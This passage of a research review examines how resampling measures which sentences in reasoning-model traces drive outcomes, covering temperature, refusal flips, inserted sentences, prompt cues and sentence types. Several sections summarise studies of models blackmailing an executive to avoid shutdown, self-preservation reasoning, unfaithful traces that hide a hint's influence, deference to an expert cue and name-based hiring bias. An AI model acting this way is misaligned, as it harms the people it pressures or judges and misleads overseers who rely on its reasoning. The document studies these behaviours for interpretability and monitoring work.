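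Lowering the temperature can make a model less likely to produce its most likely reasoning. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) explains why with a simplified model of pivotal tokens. Suppose one option has a probability of 60% and leads to ten equally likely continuations, while a second has a probability of 40% and leads to only one. The most likely full text uses the second option and has a probability of 40%, compared with 6% for each of the others. But a temperature of 0.5 raises the first option's probability to 69%, because the software sharpens each token's probabilities without accounting for what follows. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts instead would give the second option 82%.

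### Sweeps over temperature

No published study seems to have scored the same sentences at several temperatures and compared the results. *Blink of an eye* (2025) comes closest. It counts "critical windows", the short stretches of text in which an outcome becomes settled, in three models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters on MATH problems at temperatures of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. The number and size of the windows changed with temperature differently in each model, with no consistent trend. This is consistent with two opposing effects whose balance depends on the model, but the results don't show whether the windows stayed in the same places.

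Zhao (2026), in *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, changed only the temperature of the rollouts. Zhao generated one trace for each of 300 school mathematics problems at temperature 0.1, then sampled five completions after every step at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0. At each rollout temperature, traces in which the answers became less spread out at every step were more often correct than the rest, by 23, 17, 22 and 14 percentage points respectively.

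Zhao regards the result as robust to temperature. That is fair for the existence of a gap, but the sweep can't show much about its size. Three further runs with the same settings but different random seeds gave gaps of 5 to 14 points, compared with 22 in the main run, so seeds mattered at least as much as temperature. The comparison also uses whole traces, so it can't rule out that the spread grew at completely different steps at different temperatures.

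A preregistered reproduction of Zhao's study, *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), varied the temperature of the base trace instead. The median trace had 476 tokens at temperature 0.1 and 471 at 0.7, and the token limit cut off about 45% of traces at each. But among the 246 problems with a complete trace at both temperatures, only 2.8% had traces of the same length, so temperature changed nearly every individual trace.

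Studies of accuracy show similarly stable averages. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, found no significant change in nine models between temperatures of 0 and 1. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared the same two temperatures in four newer models on 1,094 questions and found that the rate of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point. The paired test in that comparison measures net change, so it would miss flipped answers, however many there were, if equal numbers flipped each way.

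Answers to individual problems are less stable than benchmark averages. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), one model solved 67% of 60 mathematics problems with greedy decoding and 60% at temperature 0.6. At 0.6, only 75% of the problems got the same answer in all three samples. Resampling studies choose problems on which answers vary, so a stable benchmark average is weak evidence that their results are stable.

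### How often refusals flip

Researchers have tested temperature's effect on refusals more directly. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, with top-p switched off. Another language model labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. The table shows the share of prompts whose label varied across the five seeds.

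| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 9.9% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 11.3% |
| 1.0 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 12.6% |

The average rises from 7.8% to 19.4%, but the pattern differs between models. Llama's flip rate nearly doubles between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0, while Qwen3's barely changes.

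Some of these flips don't come from sampling. Greedy decoding should give identical responses, but small differences in hardware arithmetic can change a token. The judge also gave mixed labels to 9 of the 154 prompts for which Qwen2.5 produced exactly the same text five times. The definition of a refusal matters even more. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share of prompts that flipped over all 20 combinations of seed and temperature fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

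A flip also doesn't mean that temperature changed a prompt's refusal rate. If a model refuses a prompt 90% of the time, five responses will be mixed in 41% of cases by chance. The rise in flips mainly shows that more prompts have uncertain outcomes at higher temperatures. Temperature therefore affects which prompts are worth studying with resampling. If a prompt always ends in a refusal at 0.3, every sentence would score zero, but at 1.0 the same prompt might have a pivotal sentence.

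Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested higher temperatures in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, using seven models, 2,650 prompts and ten seeds. At a temperature of 2.0, the models still refused in 91.9% of responses to prompts that they refused under greedy decoding. Depending on the model, however, 14.5–38.2% of those prompts got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten tries. If every prompt had the same 8.1% chance of losing its refusal on each try, the figure would be about 57%. The losses therefore seem to be concentrated in a minority of borderline prompts, although the 8.1% also includes some incoherent text, which the 14.5–38.2% excludes. The 91.9% doesn't measure the overall effect of temperature on refusals, because it leaves out prompts that the models answered under greedy decoding and might refuse at a higher temperature.

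In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) generated five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts and five final responses from each chain, all at a temperature of 0.6. In all four models, responses to the same prompt varied much less when they shared a chain of thought. The temperature used for the reasoning should therefore affect refusals more than the temperature used for the final response. The study did not score individual sentences.

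### Choosing a temperature

Yamaguchi and colleagues used the sampling settings that developers published as recommendations for their models, where these existed. Those settings are the right choice for a claim about what a sentence does when people use the model. In the phone example, someone building a monitor for the doubt about ownership needs to know the doubt's effect at the settings that users get. But users can often change the temperature. Recommended settings also differ between models, so comparing two models at their own settings can't separate a difference in reasoning from a difference in sampling.

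Macar and colleagues instead used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95 for every model. This makes the procedure uniform, but it doesn't make the models equally random. Suppose one model is split 60 to 40 between two options at temperature 1, and another is split 95 to 5. At 0.7, the first is split 64 to 36. The second is split 98.5 to 1.5, and top-p then removes the less likely option. A shared temperature of 1.0 without top-p is easier to justify because it uses each model's own probabilities, but it also allows the unlikely tokens that damage long traces.

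The two policies conflict only when comparing models, since an analyst studying one model can use its deployment settings for every prompt and sentence. Deployment settings seem the better default for comparing models too, with a check at a common temperature on the sentences that support the main claim. Detecting a 15-point difference requires about 350 rollouts per batch, so checking ten sentences with four batches each takes about 14,000 rollouts, roughly as many as a full pass over an average trace.

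A direct test would score every sentence of a fixed base trace twice at temperature 0.6 and twice at 1.0, with new rollouts each time. If scores from different temperatures agreed about as well as two sets from the same temperature, the choice of temperature would matter little for that trace. With 100 rollouts per boundary and 144 sentences, the test would take about 58,000 rollouts, a fifth of the number Bogdan and colleagues generated for their 20 traces.

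## Experiments that move sentences or change the prompt

A resampling score measures the effect of one sentence at one point in one trace. In the phone example, the doubt about ownership might have no effect in another trace or after the request is reworded. Researchers have tested this by copying sentences into other traces, moving traces to a different prompt, and changing the prompt and letting the model start again. Copied sentences mostly had little effect on the outcome, and adding one line to a prompt often left a trace with no pivotal sentence.

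### Inserting sentences into a trace

Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that might stop a model from threatening to expose someone's private information. They used the blackmail scenario and a second one about whistleblowing. Each sentence raised an alternative, a consequence, a doubt, an ethical concern, a reason to pause or a question about the approach. The sentences came from four sources:

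- the researchers, who wrote them by hand
- traces by other models
- traces by the same model from other runs
- resampling in place, where the model wrote a batch of candidates from the prefix and an embedding filter kept those with the intended meaning

Only the resampled sentences are *on-policy*, meaning the model could plausibly have written them at that point. Sentences from the other three sources had effects on the final decision that clustered near zero. Resampled sentences had larger effects that were more consistent in direction. For some targets, they cut blackmail or whistleblowing by up to 100%.

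Macar and colleagues also classified the model's immediate response to each insertion, using the 128 characters on either side of it. The model could continue as before (no effect), refer to the new sentence without changing its approach (acknowledgment), or change its approach (plan shift).

| Scenario and local effect | Resampled in place | Handwritten | Same model, other run | Other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
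| Blackmail: no effect | 11.4% | 24.5% | 27.6% | 26.1% |
| Blackmail: acknowledgment | 21.1% | 10.7% | 10.3% | 9.7% |
| Blackmail: plan shift | 67.4% | 64.7% | 62.0% | 64.2% |
| Whistleblowing: no effect | 7.1% | 14.0% | 17.8% | 25.7% |
| Whistleblowing: acknowledgment | 5.5% | 7.5% | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| Whistleblowing: plan shift | 87.4% | 78.5% | 77.8% | 70.5% |

Macar and colleagues write that models often ignore off-policy edits or quickly overwrite them. The table supports "overwrite" better than "ignore". In the blackmail scenario, off-policy sentences changed the model's immediate plan almost as often as resampled ones did, but they barely changed the final decision, so most of the difference between the two kinds of sentence must arise later in the trace.

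Some of these plan shifts also went the wrong way. In one published example, the handwritten question "But wait, is this really the right approach?" follows a remark that only one executive can start the shutdown. The model's continuation then discusses using the executive's affair against him. A general doubt applies to whatever plan comes before it, so the same question can move some traces away from blackmail and others towards blackmail.

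The percentages would be easier to interpret if the table included traces without an insertion, since a model may change its plan within 128 characters anyway. Each label also describes a single continuation, not the sentence itself. In two of the published examples, the model writes "However, that's speculative" after the same prefix, but Macar and colleagues classify one as a plan shift and the other as no effect.

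On MATH problems, resampled sentences had no local effect 32.3% of the time, the highest rate of any source, compared with 9.2% for handwritten sentences. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. Resampled sentences still had the highest average score for local effects, 3.84 on a 0–5 scale, against 3.49 to 3.59 for the other sources. The advantage of resampled sentences is therefore much clearer for decisions than for mathematics.

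### How much selection could explain

Choosing resampled candidates by their meaning does not in itself bias the result. A language model computes each prediction from the text so far, so a sentence expressing doubt leads to the same distribution of outcomes whether the model wrote it or a person typed the same words in the same place. The gap must therefore come from which words the researchers inserted, where they inserted them, or how they counted the results.

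The choice of positions clearly favours resampling. In the main experiment, Macar and colleagues used the five positions in each trace with the highest counterfactual importance. Since every base trace in the blackmail scenario ends in blackmail, the model's own alternatives at these positions probably reduce blackmail whether or not they express doubt, an advantage that handwritten sentences don't have.

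To check this, Macar and colleagues repeated the blackmail experiment at random positions and found a qualitatively similar pattern, so the choice of positions can't explain the whole gap, though it may explain part of it.

Selection can still bias the comparison when positions are chosen at random. Suppose the decision is still open at half of the positions, where any expression of doubt lowers the blackmail rate by 40 percentage points, and settled at the other half, where doubt has no effect. Handwritten doubts inserted at every position would lower the rate by 20 points on average. If the model writes doubts only where the decision is open, and the analyst skips positions where resampling produces no suitable sentence, resampled doubts would lower it by 40 points on average. Handwritten doubts would then look weaker, even though both kinds have the same effect wherever both are available.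 Comparing them only at positions that have both would remove this problem.

Small samples could also produce some of the most extreme results. Twenty traces with five positions and six kinds of sentence give 600 combinations per model. If each combination had only five suitable rollouts and a true blackmail rate of 50%, about 19 would show no blackmail by chance. That could explain some reductions of 100%, but not an average shift in one direction.

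A further control would use resampled sentences with no deterrent meaning, such as a summary of the next email. If these also reduced blackmail, part of the effect would come from removing the original sentence rather than from adding a doubt. Macar and colleagues also tested sentences chosen by an AI agent with access to the model's token probabilities. These still had less effect than resampled sentences, so making a sentence more probable was not enough to match them. Perhaps this is because a generic remark can be probable without addressing the plan.

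The experiment is good evidence that a sentence's effect depends on its context, but weaker evidence about whether pivotal sentences transfer to other traces. The condition with sentences from the same model's other runs comes closest to testing this, but the researchers chose those sentences for their meaning, not for a high score in their original traces. Many may have had little effect there either. A direct test would copy sentences with a known advantage into other traces for the same prompt and compare their advantage there with the original.

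### Why copied sentences have less effect

In a conference presentation, Macar and colleagues suggested two reasons why models disregard off-policy text. A model might detect that it did not write a sentence ("not me"), or the sentence might not fit ("not relevant").

Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, provide evidence against the first explanation. They edited half of the traces given to four large open models and asked the models whether anyone had changed the text. The models did no better than chance unless they were warned that edits were possible, and only modestly better when they were. They detected changes to other models' traces about as well as changes to their own.

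When Napa and colleagues told the models that someone had inserted a step and asked where, the models found an irrelevant step in 42.5–89.5% of cases on one benchmark, but a paraphrased step only a few percent of the time. These results suggest that a step's relevance matters more than whether the model wrote it, although text from elsewhere could still change a model's predictions even if the model cannot report the difference.

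Handwritten sentences can have large effects when they are specific and the model has no chance to recover. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tests an agent that chooses moves on a grid. The researchers appended a sentence stating that, on a second look, the agent's second-choice move was correct, then made the agent act immediately. They grouped the results by the probability the agent had previously given to its preferred move.

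| Probability before the insertion | Cases where the agent switched to the named action |
|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

These 201 cases exclude those in which the agent eventually chose the inserted action in its own trace. The results show that models do not always ignore handwritten text. But the inserted sentence names an action, while those in the blackmail experiment mostly raise vague doubts. The agent also cannot reason further before it acts, and the forced-answer tests by Bogdan and colleagues have the same limitation.

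*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that inserting random text or characters often made the remaining reasoning more than 50% longer, even where models recovered and reached the right answer. Paraphrasing the existing trace made the rest about 60% shorter for most models, which the study links to a loss of expressed doubt. The paraphrasing result matters for semantic filters, which are based on the assumption that a restatement has the same effect as the original. The study paraphrased the trace so far rather than one sentence, so it doesn't show how much the effect of a single restatement differs from that of the original.

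Another intervention deletes a sentence and leaves the rest of the trace in place. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), removing a single important step or replacing it with filler usually changed little, because the model could recover the answer from other steps. Such a step can still have a high resampling score. If step 10 produces a number and step 11 repeats it, deleting step 10 leaves the number in the text. Resampling from before step 10 removes both steps, and the model may calculate a different number.

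### Moving a trace to a different prompt

Macar and colleagues also kept the text of a trace intact and changed the prompt that preceded it. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, with and without a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They ran each version 100 times and found 40 questions where the hint raised the share of runs giving the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each of these questions, they hand-picked one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

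They then removed the hint from the prompt and placed the first sentence of the trace after it, then the first two, and so on to the end. They generated 100 rollouts from each prefix. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, an earlier post about the experiment, illustrates the calculation with a 30-sentence trace. If the model gives the hinted answer 10% of the time without the hint, and 30% of the time after the first eight sentences of the hinted trace, those eight sentences raised the rate by 20 percentage points.

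The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as the researchers moved more of the trace. Macar and colleagues summarize this as "no single pivot point". The word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30% less often when the model had the hint. The researchers conclude that a hint nudges many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to backtrack.

The rate was bound to rise somewhat, because every trace ends with the hinted answer and a model given a finished argument for B will usually answer B. But the rate rises well before the end. If the model without the hint had treated the reasoning as plainly wrong, the rate would have stayed low until the trace stated its answer.

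Gradual change may not be specific to hints. Du and colleagues found that most unhinted thinking-mode traces with wrong answers also reach them without one dominant step. Comparing hinted traces with unhinted ones that reach the same wrong answer would show how much the hint adds. The researchers who ran the hint experiment also excluded traces that mention the hint, so they may have missed pivotal sentences such as "The professor says B, so I'll go with B."

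The average curve over all 40 questions can't show that change is gradual either, because it would rise smoothly even if every trace jumped once at a different point. The individual curves are better evidence, and the paper plots ten of them. With 100 rollouts per prefix, a jump of 40 points would be visible in these curves, but the contribution of a typical sentence would not. In the illustration, eight sentences add 20 points, an average of 2.5 points each. Detecting a single change of that size when the rate is near 20% would take about 4,000 rollouts per prefix.

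The experiment shows that a *series* of sentences keeps an effect when the prompt changes. The individual sentences can't all keep the same scores, though, because the total of their advantages depends on the starting rate. Suppose the hint raises the starting rate for the hinted answer from 10% to 40%, and the complete trace leads to that answer every time under both prompts. The advantages then add up to 60 percentage points with the hint and 90 without it, so at least one sentence must have a larger effect without the hint. Scoring the same sentences under both prompts would show which ones do.

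The earlier post reports that the sentences that most increased the chance of the hinted answer also tended to be the ones the hint made more likely to appear. A prompt can therefore affect both how often a sentence appears and what effect it has when it does. A study that moves fixed text measures only the second of these.

### Moving a trace to a different model

Other researchers give one model's trace to another. The blog post *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning* describes using the same procedure to give the 14-billion-parameter model's hinted traces to two smaller models, and concludes that the nudge transfers to them. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026), reading as little as the first 20% of a stronger model's trace let weaker models solve problems they had previously failed. Traces helped more within a model family, but Qwen3-0.6B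 also benefited from those of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

A prefix can help a second model even if the two models have different pivotal sentences. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) separates several reasons why a trace may help another model: it may already contain the answer or supply part of the reasoning, or the second model may have been able to solve the problem anyway. Even when the reasoning itself helps, both models' rates can rise from 20% to 90% over the same ten sentences, with one jumping at the third sentence and the other at the ninth. Comparing the rates after every sentence would reveal this difference, but comparing them only after 20% or 40% of the trace would not.

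### Adding a cue to the prompt

Du and colleagues changed the prompt and let the model write a new trace. They took 100 anecdotes from Scruples, a collection of posts by people asking an online forum whether they had behaved badly. In all 100, readers strongly agreed that the poster was in the wrong. Qwen3-1.7B, in thinking mode, judged each anecdote once without a cue and once with an added sentence saying that an expert thought the poster was *not* in the wrong.

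The cue raised the number of cases in which the model sided with the author from 37 to 95. Du and colleagues then generated 50 rollouts at each sentence and applied their changepoint procedure. Of the responses without the cue, 58% had at least one consequential step, compared with 15% of those with it. The share of all steps that were consequential fell from 5.0% without the cue to 1.4% with it.

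The 43-point drop has a standard error of about 6 points, so one response per prompt is enough for this comparison, though it gives little information about any single anecdote. Trace length doesn't explain the drop, since responses averaged 18.9 steps without the cue and 16.4 with it.

The drop appeared in the 58 anecdotes where the cue switched the model's answer to the expert's view, and also in the 37 where the model already agreed with the expert. In those 37, the model had often needed a consequential step to reach its answer without the cue, but with the cue that answer was almost certain from the start. The two sets of traces looked alike in the remaining five cases, where the model resisted the cue, but Du and colleagues rightly treat five as too few for a conclusion.

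The high starting rate explains most of this. If 97% of rollouts give the answer the author favors before the first sentence is written, the rate can rise by only 3 points over the trace. A sentence could still matter by lowering the rate before a later one restores it, but no sentence can raise it much above where it started. The cue has in effect become the pivotal sentence, but the procedure doesn't score it because it is in the prompt. A monitor that looks for a pivotal sentence in the trace could therefore find none after a user adds one line to a request.

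But the cue test changes the prompt and the trace together, so it doesn't show how the cue changes the effect of a particular sentence. Suppose the model condemned an anecdote's author without the cue and excused him with it. If an analyst placed the original, condemning trace after the cued prompt, its sentences would have to raise the probability of an answer that the cue had made rare, so their effects might be larger than before. Du and colleagues show that pivots mostly disappear from the traces the model writes *with* the cue, but the old sentences could still be pivotal if the model wrote them.

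This also reconciles the cue test with the gradual changes that Macar and colleagues found. Du and colleagues kept the cue in the prompt during resampling, so most outcomes were settled early. Macar and colleagues removed the hint, so the sentences had to produce the answer without it. The two studies also used different models, questions and hints, and the hints on the MMLU questions may have been weaker.

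### Paraphrased prompts

Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning would be a milder test. A sentence's score has little practical use if the sentence is pivotal only for one exact wording of the prompt. No published study appears to have paraphrased a prompt and then recalculated each sentence's importance.

The usual paraphrase test compares final choices. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of which of two threatened things a model would attend to first, paired 262 prompts with paraphrases. The researchers ran each paraphrase four times and found no statistically reliable shift in four models' choices. This suggests that average behaviour is stable under paraphrase, but the same average can come from different reasoning. For example, two wordings could each produce 50% refusals, one because of doubts about ownership and the other because of worries about privacy.

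*Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) examines the reasoning more directly by clustering a model's solutions according to the model's internal activations. These clusters largely match the approach the model takes. In seven of eight models, 70–84% of paraphrased problems stayed in the original cluster, compared with only 48% in Mistral-7B-Instruct. Asking for a different approach changed the cluster in 60–96% of cases.

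For most of these models, then, a paraphrase moved 16% to 30% of problems to another cluster. If a different cluster means a different method, a sentence that was pivotal for the old method may never appear. Even when a problem stays in its cluster, the model may make its decision at a different sentence, because a cluster describes a whole solution.

A test of sentence scores would need to measure both whether a sentence's effect persists when the prompt is paraphrased and whether the sentence still occurs. For the first, an analyst could place the original trace after each paraphrase and generate 400 rollouts at each boundary of its top sentence. Ten paraphrases would take 8,000 rollouts, fewer than a full pass over an average trace. Each advantage would have a standard error of about 0.035, so a difference of 14 points between two wordings would usually be detectable. For the second, the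 analyst would generate new traces from every paraphrase and count how many contain the same thought. The analyst would also need to repeat both measurements on the original wording, with new rollouts and new traces, because the score and the count vary even between runs of an unchanged prompt.

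## Patterns that recur across traces, datasets and models

An analyst who wants to generalize beyond one sentence in one trace can ask whether a kind of sentence tends to matter, or whether a particular sentence will matter again elsewhere. In the phone example, expressions of doubt might raise refusals more than other sentences do on average, even if most individual doubts have no effect. Several studies find that some kinds of sentence score higher than others, although the ranking changes with the task. There is much less evidence that a sentence's kind or wording predicts whether it will be pivotal.

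### Which types of sentence score highest

Bogdan and colleagues had a language model sort sentences into eight types: restating the problem, planning, recalling facts, computing, managing uncertainty (which includes backtracking), summarizing results, checking, and stating the final answer. Among the five most common types, planning and managing uncertainty had the highest average counterfactual importance. Of the rarer types, restating the problem scored fairly high, checking scored low, and stating the final answer scored lowest. When they measured importance with forced answers instead, computing ranked first.

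In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, planning and uncertainty management again scored higher than computation and fact recall. Bogdan and colleagues conclude that the pattern generalizes beyond one model. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears, because both models worked on the same ten problems. DeepSeek also trained both on reasoning written by its larger R1 model, so they may share its style.

Ten problems are also a small sample for ranking sentence types. The 20 traces contain up to about 450 planning sentences, or 45 per problem, and sentences from the same problem tend to have similar scores. If $m$ is the number of sentences per problem and $\rho$ is the correlation between their scores, the variance of the average is $1+(m-1)\rho$ times what it would be for independent sentences. Even with $\rho = 0.05$, that factor is 3.2, so 450 sentences give as much information as about 140 independent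 ones. Fewer than about 20 sentences state a final answer, so the average for that type is even less certain.

A few sentences with very high scores can also dominate an average KL score. A sentence that moves the rate of an outcome from 25% to 75% scores 0.55, about as much as 300 sentences that each move it from 50% to 53% combined. A high average for planning sentences could therefore come from many moderately important sentences or from a few decisive ones.

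Du and colleagues used nearly the same types, but measured how often a step of each type was consequential, meaning that it changed the chance of the trace's final answer by more than 10 points. The table compares the leading types. The rows for Du and colleagues describe Qwen3-1.7B on two years of AIME (a hard mathematics competition) and on GSM8K (a set of school problems).

| Study | Final answer of the base trace | Leading types |
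|---|---|---|
| Bogdan and colleagues | Right and wrong | Planning, managing uncertainty |
| Du and colleagues, thinking mode off | Right | Managing uncertainty, checking |
| Du and colleagues, thinking mode off | Wrong | Stating the final answer |
| Du and colleagues, thinking mode on | Right | Computation, managing uncertainty |
| Du and colleagues, thinking mode on | Wrong | Stating the final answer |

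Managing uncertainty is the only sentence type that ranks near the top in both studies, and in Du and colleagues' study this holds mainly for right answers. Du and colleagues do not single out planning. Stating the final answer ranks last in *Thought Anchors* but first for wrong responses in Du and colleagues' study. They suggest that, with thinking mode off, the model often invents a wrong answer at the end instead of building towards it.

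Some of the disagreement probably comes from the methods. Du and colleagues use steps that are often longer than a sentence, so a step labelled as managing uncertainty may also contain the calculation that fixed the mistake. They sampled at a temperature of 1.0 rather than 0.6, which can make calculations go wrong more often and so matter more. The embedding filter in *Thought Anchors* probably also lowers the scores of calculations. Du and colleagues use no filter, which should lower the scores of steps the model usually repeats, including many calculations, yet computation still ranks high in thinking mode.

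### How stable the rankings are

Du and colleagues found that, within their setup, the rankings were largely stable across models from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on the harder datasets. Uncertainty management and checking stayed at the top for right answers. This is better evidence than the comparison in *Thought Anchors* because it covers 180 problems, but all three models belong to the Qwen3 family.

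GSM8K was the exception, perhaps partly because it has few consequential steps to rank. Each model generated 300 responses to GSM8K problems, typically with 11 to 15 steps each, or about 4,000 steps per model. At the smallest model's overall rate of 1.8%, about 70 of these would be consequential. Dividing 70 steps among nine types (Du and colleagues added one for formatting) and two kinds of outcome leaves so few in each group that chance could easily change the ranking.

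In thinking mode, the rankings agreed only partly across datasets. For right answers, managing uncertainty came first on both AIME datasets, and computation came first on GSM8K. Stating the final answer came second on one AIME dataset but near the bottom on the other two. The changepoint procedure labelled 617 steps in the thinking-mode traces, an average of about 11 for each combination of type, outcome and dataset. The differences between datasets may therefore be noise, and the leading types are more trustworthy than the order of the rest.

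In the blackmail study by Macar and colleagues, self-preservation sentences had low resilience across versions of Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek-R1. This agreement between model families makes it unlikely that the result is specific to one model, but all the traces come from one scenario and one procedure, so any bias in the method would affect all of them.

Even a stable ranking of sentence types is weak evidence about any single sentence. If a type were five times as likely to be consequential as the average step in the smallest model's traces, only about 9% of its steps would be consequential, and an analyst who flagged every sentence of that type would be wrong about 91% of the time.

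### A test on legal reasoning

JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz applied the method to fictional criminal cases in a post on the forum LessWrong. They had a language model write 92 cases with ambiguous evidence, then asked reasoning models for a verdict of guilty or innocent. In one case, police find 47 grams of cocaine in the defendant's home. The law presumes an intent to sell above 28 grams, but the defendant says he bought in bulk for himself. The resampling used the 18 cases in which ten runs produced between three and seven guilty verdicts.

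The sentences with the largest effects on a 70-billion-parameter model's verdict mostly recalled facts rather than making plans or managing uncertainty. JeaniceK and colleagues suggest that a verdict depends on weighing many facts, while mathematics depends on a sequence of steps. That is plausible in the cocaine case, where the model has little to plan but its verdict could depend on whether it next recalls the legal threshold or the defendant's explanation.

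The result may simply reflect that the model spent much of its reasoning recalling facts. If half of all sentences recall facts, about half of the top sentences will too, even if sentence type makes no difference. Testing whether type matters requires the share of each type that is pivotal, as in the analysis by Du and colleagues, rather than the share of pivotal sentences that belong to each type.

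JeaniceK and colleagues' five-day project produced rough measurements. They report 100 rollouts per case, and if they spread these over all the sentences in a trace, each sentence got only a few. They repeated the test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on five cases with 10 rollouts, too few to reliably detect jumps smaller than about 50 points. The post gives good reason to doubt that planning matters most in every domain, but it doesn't establish what matters most in law.

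### Pooling similar sentences from many traces

Broad types such as "recalling facts" combine sentences about very different things. In their résumé study, Macar and colleagues instead grouped sentences by content. Qwen3-8B read a résumé for a mid-level IT job and decided whether to interview the candidate. The researchers varied only the candidate's name, to suggest a Black or White man or woman. They chose eight prompts on which the model's decision varied, with an average interview rate of 46%.

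They replaced names and pronouns with neutral words, then used an embedding model to sort each résumé's sentences into 32 clusters. A cluster's effect is the average change in the interview rate over its sentences. Each of the 500 traces per résumé and name contributes only one rollout per sentence, but averaging over a cluster of 2,000 sentences reduces the standard error of its effect to about 1.6 percentage points when interview rates are near 50%.

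The table shows sentences that appear among the five most positive or five most negative clusters for several résumés. Each number is the percentage-point change in the interview rate for one résumé.

| Representative sentence | Effects in different résumés |
|---|---|
| "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" | +1.2, +1.9, +2.1, +3.0, +3.2, +5.4, +6.2, +7.5 |
| "But the job is mid-level" | −1.5, −1.0, −1.0, −0.4 |
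| "So maybe he's overqualified" | +1.0, +1.0, +1.3, +1.3 |
| "The candidate is John Smith" | −2.6, −2.5, −0.8, −0.6, +1.5 |
| "Okay, let's see" | −1.6, −1.2, +2.0 |

The reminder that the decision concerns only an interview raised the rate for all eight résumés, by an average of 3.8 points. Macar and colleagues explain that the reminder lowers the bar because an interview is less of a commitment than a job offer. This is the best available evidence that a particular thought has a similar effect across traces and prompts, although every prompt used the same job and the same model.

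Most of the other effects are too small to interpret. "Okay, let's see" contains no information about the candidate, yet its effect ranges from −1.6 to +2.0 points, about what noise would produce. Macar and colleagues write that describing a candidate as overqualified strongly discouraged an interview, but the sentence "So maybe he's overqualified" is among the most *positive* clusters for four résumés. These effects are about one point, which noise could explain. Alternatively, earlier remarks about seniority may have already lowered the interview rate, so that a tentative "maybe" was more favorable to the candidate than what the model would otherwise have written.

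Macar and colleagues also found that clusters that appeared more often for Black women than for White men tended to favour an interview, with a correlation of 0.25. This agrees with the direction of bias in earlier work, but a cluster's effect accounts for only about 6% of the variation in how its frequency differs between the two groups. Noise in the effects would weaken the correlation. The p-value of 0.004 also fits the 16 clusters per résumé used in a related regression better than the 32 given in the description of the method.

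That regression estimated that differences in which sentences appeared accounted for 77.5% of the gap between the two groups of candidates on average, and the result was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. Because the regression doesn't use resampling, it can't distinguish sentences that cause a decision from sentences that only report the decision. For example, "Therefore, the answer is no" almost always precedes a rejection but, as Macar and colleagues note, has hardly any effect of its own. If the regression included clusters of sentences like this one, the 77.5% would overstate how much the reasoning contributed.

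A pooled effect also doesn't show how often a sentence is pivotal. An average effect of 4 points could mean that the sentence adds 4 points in every trace, or that it adds 50 points in 8% of traces and nothing in the rest. More rollouts at a random sample of sentences from the cluster would distinguish these cases.

### Predicting importance from the text

If pivotal sentences had recognizable features in common, a reader who had seen many of them should be able to find new ones. Du and colleagues tested this using four language models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters as judges. They gave each judge the question, the target answer, the full response and one step, and asked it to estimate how much the step changed the chance of reaching the response's final answer. They also trained the same four models as critics on measured rollout results. A critic predicts the chance of reaching that answer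 from each prefix, and it estimates a step's advantage as the change in this prediction from before the step to after it.

Accuracy would be misleading because only about 2% of steps are consequential, so a judge that always answered "no" would be right about 98% of the time. Du and colleagues instead ranked the steps by predicted importance and checked the ranking from the top. *Precision* is the share of selected steps that are consequential, and *recall* is the share of all consequential steps selected so far. The area under the precision-recall curve summarizes the ranking's quality. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.02, the share of consequential steps.

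The labels come from noisy rollouts, so a perfect score is unrealistic. Du and colleagues instead use a *noise ceiling* of about 0.6, which shows how well one noisy measurement predicts another. To calculate it, they rank sentences by raw advantages from one half of the rollouts and compute the area under the curve against labels from the other half.

A predictor can beat this ceiling, because the ceiling ranks steps by raw advantages from only 25 rollouts per prefix, and ranking by the true advantages would be better. The largest critics beat it in a test on wrong responses from Qwen3-8B. Of the 0.5% of steps they ranked highest, 63–64% were consequential, compared with 57% for the ceiling. The gap between a predictor and the ceiling therefore understates how much the predictor could still improve.

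The best untrained judge had an area of 0.065, about one ninth of the ceiling. Asking the judges to estimate the chance of the final answer before and after a step was no better than guessing at any size. Trained critics did much better, but mostly on wrong responses, as the table shows for Qwen3-1.7B with thinking mode off.

| Measure | Wrong responses | Right responses |
|---|---|---|
| Critics' area under the curve | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
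| Noise ceiling for the area | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Critics' precision in the top 0.5% of steps | 55–60% | 8–16% |
| Noise ceiling for that precision | 61–62% | 72% |

If the critics chose 50 steps out of 10,000, about 28 to 30 would be consequential in wrong responses, but only 4 to 8 in right ones. The same gap appeared on AMC 23, a competition that was not in the training data.

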